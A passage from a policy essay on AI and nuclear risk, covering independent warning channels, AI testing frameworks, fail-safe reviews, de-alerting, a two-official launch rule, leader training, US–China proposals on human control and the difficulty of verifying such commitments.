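**Independent warning.** Participants in the same meeting wanted backup systems wherever AI might add to nuclear risk. In early warning, that could mean keeping one route from sensor to command post free of machine learning. Officers could then treat a warning as confirmed only if it arrived by both routes. With the illustrative figures from the two-sensor example, false confirmations would fall to 1 day in 100 million, but the share of attacks left unconfirmed would rise from 1 percent to about 2 percent.

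Anyone who worries more about missing an attack than about a false alarm will dislike that trade-off. But if only one route gave a warning, officers could still move the president to safety and get the bombers off the ground while they looked for the cause of the disagreement.

**Testing.** The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes a common set of tests for any AI that the United States wants to use in NC3 or warhead maintenance. Testers would measure how often a model makes things up when given data similar to what it would handle in service. They would observe whether operators still oversee the model properly when tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also simulate attacks on the system and study how the software and its operators respond.

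Strategic Command, the warhead agency, the military research agency DARPA and two Pentagon policy offices would write the framework. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office would then apply it. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, where defence and energy officials approve requirements and trade-offs for the arsenal. The council now has too little expertise in AI.

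The plan's weakness is that Strategic Command would help judge tools it wants to use. The proposal sets no pass mark and gives nobody a veto, so a poor result might lead only to a memo raising concerns. Congress could fix this by requiring a senior official outside Strategic Command to certify the results, much as Gillibrand's bill would for some uses.

Shanahan makes a point that is harder to answer, which is that no simulation can reproduce the whole nuclear enterprise in a crisis. Testing can reveal faults, but it cannot prove that a system will behave well in a real crisis. Models also change quickly. If testing takes nine months and the supplier replaces the model every four months, the military has to choose between an outdated model and an untested one, and for nuclear work it should choose the outdated one.

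A record of AI's contribution to a briefing would show a general which sentences came from a model, what sources the model used and who had checked them. The record would have to stay attached to the text as it passed from analyst to planner to president. Investigators could also use the record after an exercise or a false alarm to find where an error began.

The results of *The Nuclear Biscuit* suggest that labels showing where AI was used may achieve little by themselves. Once AI has contributed to every page of a briefing, a label on every page gives the reader no useful information. Marking the judgements that no person has checked against the evidence would be more useful, because a president could then ask someone to check them.

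### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is an independent, periodic examination of the safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. The Kirkpatrick Commission carried out the first major American review after Senator Sam Nunn pressed the administration of George H.W. Bush for one. According to *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024), the commission authorised more than 50 steps in 1992 to prevent such use.

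In the defence act for 2022, Congress ordered another independent review of the "safety, security, and reliability" of nuclear systems, similar to the first. The Pentagon said the review would cover the weapons, NC3 and the systems that detect and assess an attack. According to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*, the review ended in 2024 and Congress received a briefing. NTI does not report the findings or say how closely the reviewers looked at AI.

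The Nuclear Threat Initiative now wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out reviews designed with AI in mind. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can test new technology adequately. Williams argues that AI may undermine all three assumptions. The European Leadership Network suggests that reviewers also ask whether someone could corrupt the AI's data or output, whether it is clear who is responsible for each step, and whether people can still interrupt an automated process.

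Andreasen stresses that a state can carry out one of these reviews without any agreement or verification. APLN (2026), a policy network in the Asia-Pacific region, considers this the main reason the reviews could build confidence while arms control is stalled. A government that finds a flaw in its own system is safer even if its rival does nothing.

But secrecy makes it easy to ignore the results. Outsiders do not know which recommendations of the 2024 review the Pentagon accepted, or whether any concerned AI. A government could keep the flaws secret and still publish the review's scope, the number of recommendations and how many it had carried out. The two American reviews were also 32 years apart, which is too long to wait. A new review should take place whenever the military gives AI a new role, however recent the last one was.

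It is also unclear how many other governments are interested. NTI says it has held workshops with "officials and experts" from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. APLN's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* describes the participants from the same five countries as "non-governmental partners". Even if officials attended, discussing reviews at a workshop falls well short of conducting one. Neither list includes Russia.

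Andreasen would let reviewers consider large changes as well as technical repairs, including a way to destroy a missile after a mistaken launch. But an enemy who learned to send the destruct signal could use it to defeat a real retaliation. Other items on his list would change the launch decision itself, which is more controversial.

### More time to decide

Some specialists believe that extra time would do more good than any rule about AI. A false warning, a misleading summary or a faked speech can cause a launch only if someone acts on it before anyone finds the mistake. Extra time helps whether the mistake came from a language model, a 46-cent chip or an exhausted analyst. A speaker at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting added that delay can also calm a crisis by giving people time for diplomacy.

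The simplest way to gain time is to stop relying on launch on warning. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that the only purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. An American president could then wait for confirmation of an attack before retaliating from submarines.

De-alerting goes further by making missiles physically slower to launch, for example by storing the warheads separately, as China traditionally has. A president can reverse a change of plan in a minute, perhaps during the crisis it was meant for, but de-alerting takes longer to reverse because a crew has to drive out to each missile and fit a warhead.

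Critics fear that both reforms would weaken deterrence. If an enemy expected the president to wait, it might think it could destroy America's 400 missile silos before the missiles launched. But the enemy would still face retaliation from the submarines.

A more serious problem with de-alerting is that in a crisis both sides might race to put their missiles back on alert, and each side's preparations would look like the start of an attack. Keeping some submarines ready at sea would reduce the danger, because the side that finished first still could not escape retaliation. This works less well for a state that has few submarines or doubts that they would survive. Such a state would give up more than the United States by de-alerting, so it would have good reason to refuse an identical rule.

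Time to check an AI's judgements is also of little use to people who see no reason to check them, like the staff in the example of the twelve trucks. Records showing which judgements no one has checked would give them a reason to do so.

### A second official

The Union of Concerned Scientists argues against giving the president sole authority to order a nuclear launch. It cites a 2017 bill that would have required Congress to declare war before a president could use nuclear weapons first, but would still have let the president order retaliation alone.

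Because of that exception, the bill would not in practice have stopped a president from launching in response to a false warning. The president would be starting a nuclear war while sincerely believing that the other side had started it. To prevent such a launch, a rule would have to require a second official's consent to any launch ordered before a nuclear explosion had occurred.

Requiring a second official to approve a launch would help more if that person judged the warning independently of the president. Suppose 100 false alarms reached a president, who would wrongly approve a launch in 10 of them. If the second official were equally fallible but judged independently, both would approve in only 1 of the 100. If both had read the same AI-written briefing, and the second official therefore agreed with 8 of the president's 10 wrong approvals, both would approve in 8. The second official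 should get a separate briefing from different staff, because otherwise the rule would add little protection.

Requiring two people also makes it easier for an enemy to block a valid order by killing or cutting off one of them. If each were reachable 95 percent of the time, both would be reachable only about 90 percent of the time. Allowing any of three named officials to give consent would bring the figure back to almost 95 percent, provided they were not all in the same building. People who think any visible delay could tempt an enemy to attack would still object, but the delay would apply only before an explosion. After one, the president could still order retaliation alone.

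### Teaching leaders to question AI

Singer recommends teaching political and military leaders more about what AI can and cannot do. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) points out that Washington and Beijing could each train their commanders better without waiting for the other. The results from the West Point cadets give this some support.

Training is less promising for presidents than for cadets. New presidents have many other things to learn, and they may not apply a lesson learned in calm conditions when they have eight frightening minutes to decide. Horowitz and Kahn also found signs that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. It would probably be better to train the whole briefing team in exercises where some AI reports contain planted errors and others are correct. The exercises need correct reports because a team that learned only to reject AI reports could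 dismiss a true warning.

### Agreements between rivals

**Shared definitions.** SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) found limited clarity about what governments mean by "human in the loop", "human control" and similar terms, which it describes as an obstacle to common standards. American and Chinese experts have worked on the problem since 2019 in an unofficial dialogue run by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* says the two teams chose to write parallel glossaries. Modern Diplomacy reported that, as of October 2025, the teams had not agreed on a joint glossary and the American terms did not include "meaningful human control".

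Biden and Xi may have been able to agree on "human control" only because the phrase is vague, and demanding a precise definition could reopen the argument. Negotiators might do better to leave the phrase undefined and list the actions that require a person, such as authenticating an order or turning a key. Two governments can agree that a machine must not take a particular action even if they define control differently. The think tank CNAS (2026) wants to move the discussion of AI in nuclear operations to the working level, where experts could deal with such details.

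**The September 2026 proposals.** Two participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, published separate American and Chinese views in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Baptista and Chen (2026), in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, summarise them for Reuters:

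| | Sisson | Jiang |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use | | AI must not decide independently to use nuclear weapons |
| Cyber attacks on nuclear command | Only humans may start an AI-enabled attack | AI must not attack autonomously |
| Other infrastructure | The same rule for strategically important systems | Protections for energy, finance and healthcare |
| Communication | | A military hotline for AI incidents |
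| Definitions | | A shared meaning for "meaningful human control" |

Both rules on nuclear command concern who starts the attack, so a general could still order a cyber attack on the other side's warning network. A pledge never to attack such networks would do more to calm a government that found an intruder in one. It would also be much harder to negotiate, because it would put useful military targets off limits where the networks also serve conventional forces, and because each side would want to keep spying. The narrower rule is still worth having because it would prohibit attacks that neither government had chosen and require both to give up very little.

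**Incident notification.** Jiang's hotline would let one government tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the value of such hotlines. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023, and Freeman thinks that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has agreed on a response, which may take days.

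China and the United States could reduce that delay by agreeing on a few messages in advance. A duty officer might have standing permission to report that "we did not order this and are investigating". Regular tests, which the European Leadership Network recommends for all hotlines, would show whether anyone answers. Chinese leaders would still have to grant that permission beforehand, and US officials would have to believe the message.

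Neither the US nor the Chinese government has endorsed the proposals, but both have moved in a similar direction. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that after Trump and Xi met in September, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on "super intelligence", with the next exchange due by November. In its account of the meeting, China affirmed that AI "must be kept under human control". Lonergan notes that these arrangements include no enforcement or verification, and assesses them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other.

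**Wider agreements.** Breaking Defense (2025) published a proposal for Trump and Xi to bring other nuclear powers into the 2024 statement. The European Leadership Network suggests borrowing from the Vienna Document, under which European states exchange military information and announce large exercises. States could begin by explaining their principles for human control and giving notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems.

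Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) considers two obstacles that sceptics raise to lasting agreements on AI real but overstated: AI changes quickly, and private companies control much of it. The pace that matters is how fast armed forces can absorb AI, which is much slower than the pace of new models. AI's commercial origins can even help, because companies' testing practices are partly public and negotiators can refer to them without exposing secret programmes.

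### How could one state check another?

A state would find it difficult to prove that it kept humans in control. It could show foreign inspectors its software, but it might run a different version after they left, and the inspection could teach a rival how to interfere with the system. It could also invite observers to watch crews authenticate an order and turn their keys, but they would learn only that the human step exists, not whether the system can bypass it.

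Physical arrangements are easier to check than software, though none is easy:

| Commitment | What a rival might observe | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Humans carry out every launch | Crews at work during an exercise | Software that bypasses them |
| Warning AI has no link to launch systems | The wiring, if inspectors got in | A link that engineers add later |
| Warheads stay apart from missiles | Vehicles moving between depots and bases | Spare warheads already at the bases |
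| No cyber attacks on nuclear command | Intrusions that defenders find | Intrusions they miss, and who ordered them |

The third commitment, to keep warheads in storage, is the most useful for this purpose. A government that needs hours to prepare a launch has little use for an automatic trigger, so a rival that can confirm the warheads are in storage has less reason to worry about the code.

Another approach is to ask states to describe how they manage the risk. In *Reducing Nuclear Risks*, Williams (2026) proposes that governments without nuclear weapons pay an independent organisation to collect public information about each nuclear state's methods. These governments would use the results to create a voluntary form for reporting on process, such as how a state assesses new technology and who oversees it. Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states report regularly to a standing group of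 experts, and he also calls for independent audits in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026).

A government can lie on a form, but it would have to keep the false account consistent for years, despite staff changes and whatever foreign intelligence services learn by other means. Refusing to answer a question that other nuclear powers have answered would also be informative. Even so, a rival would remain far from certain.

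How certain a state needs to be that a rival is keeping a promise depends on what the state would lose if the rival cheated. A state that secretly automated its nuclear retaliation would endanger everyone, but it would still be unable to disarm an opponent that had kept its human crews. The opponent would therefore have little reason to abandon its own promise for fear that the other side had cheated, and states can sensibly keep humans in control without verification. They have more reason to be wary of an unverified pledge not to launch cyber attacks on each other's command networks, because secret access could give the cheater an advantage in a war.

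### Are pledges on AI launch merely symbolic?

Singer, who would rather regulate hypersonic weapons, calls measures to keep AI away from nuclear weapons "purely symbolic". Perry World House partly agrees, noting that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow launch by algorithm but have not yet formally renounced it. If disavowing it is that easy, it is odd that the nuclear powers have avoided a binding commitment.

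A binding ban on fully automatic launch systems would have some practical value. Perimeter shows that a government can want a system that works after its leaders are dead, and a ban would give engineers and officers grounds to object before anyone built a fully automatic version. Singer is right, though, that a ban would not address false warnings, bad advice or arms racing.

Limits on hypersonic missiles would be easier to verify than limits on software, because foreign governments can watch missile tests and count launchers. But in the Minot example, replacing glide vehicles with ordinary ballistic missiles would add only three minutes to the total warning time. It would add more to the time left after radar confirmation, but an enemy could cancel much of that gain by firing ballistic missiles on a flatter path.

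The limits would also be hard to negotiate. Russia and China value glide vehicles because these can evade American missile defences, and in January 2025 Trump announced a large expansion of those defences, the "Golden Dome". Both would probably want limits on the defences in return. The United States could stop relying on launch on warning without such a bargain, and the president could then wait for radar confirmation whichever kind of missile was coming.
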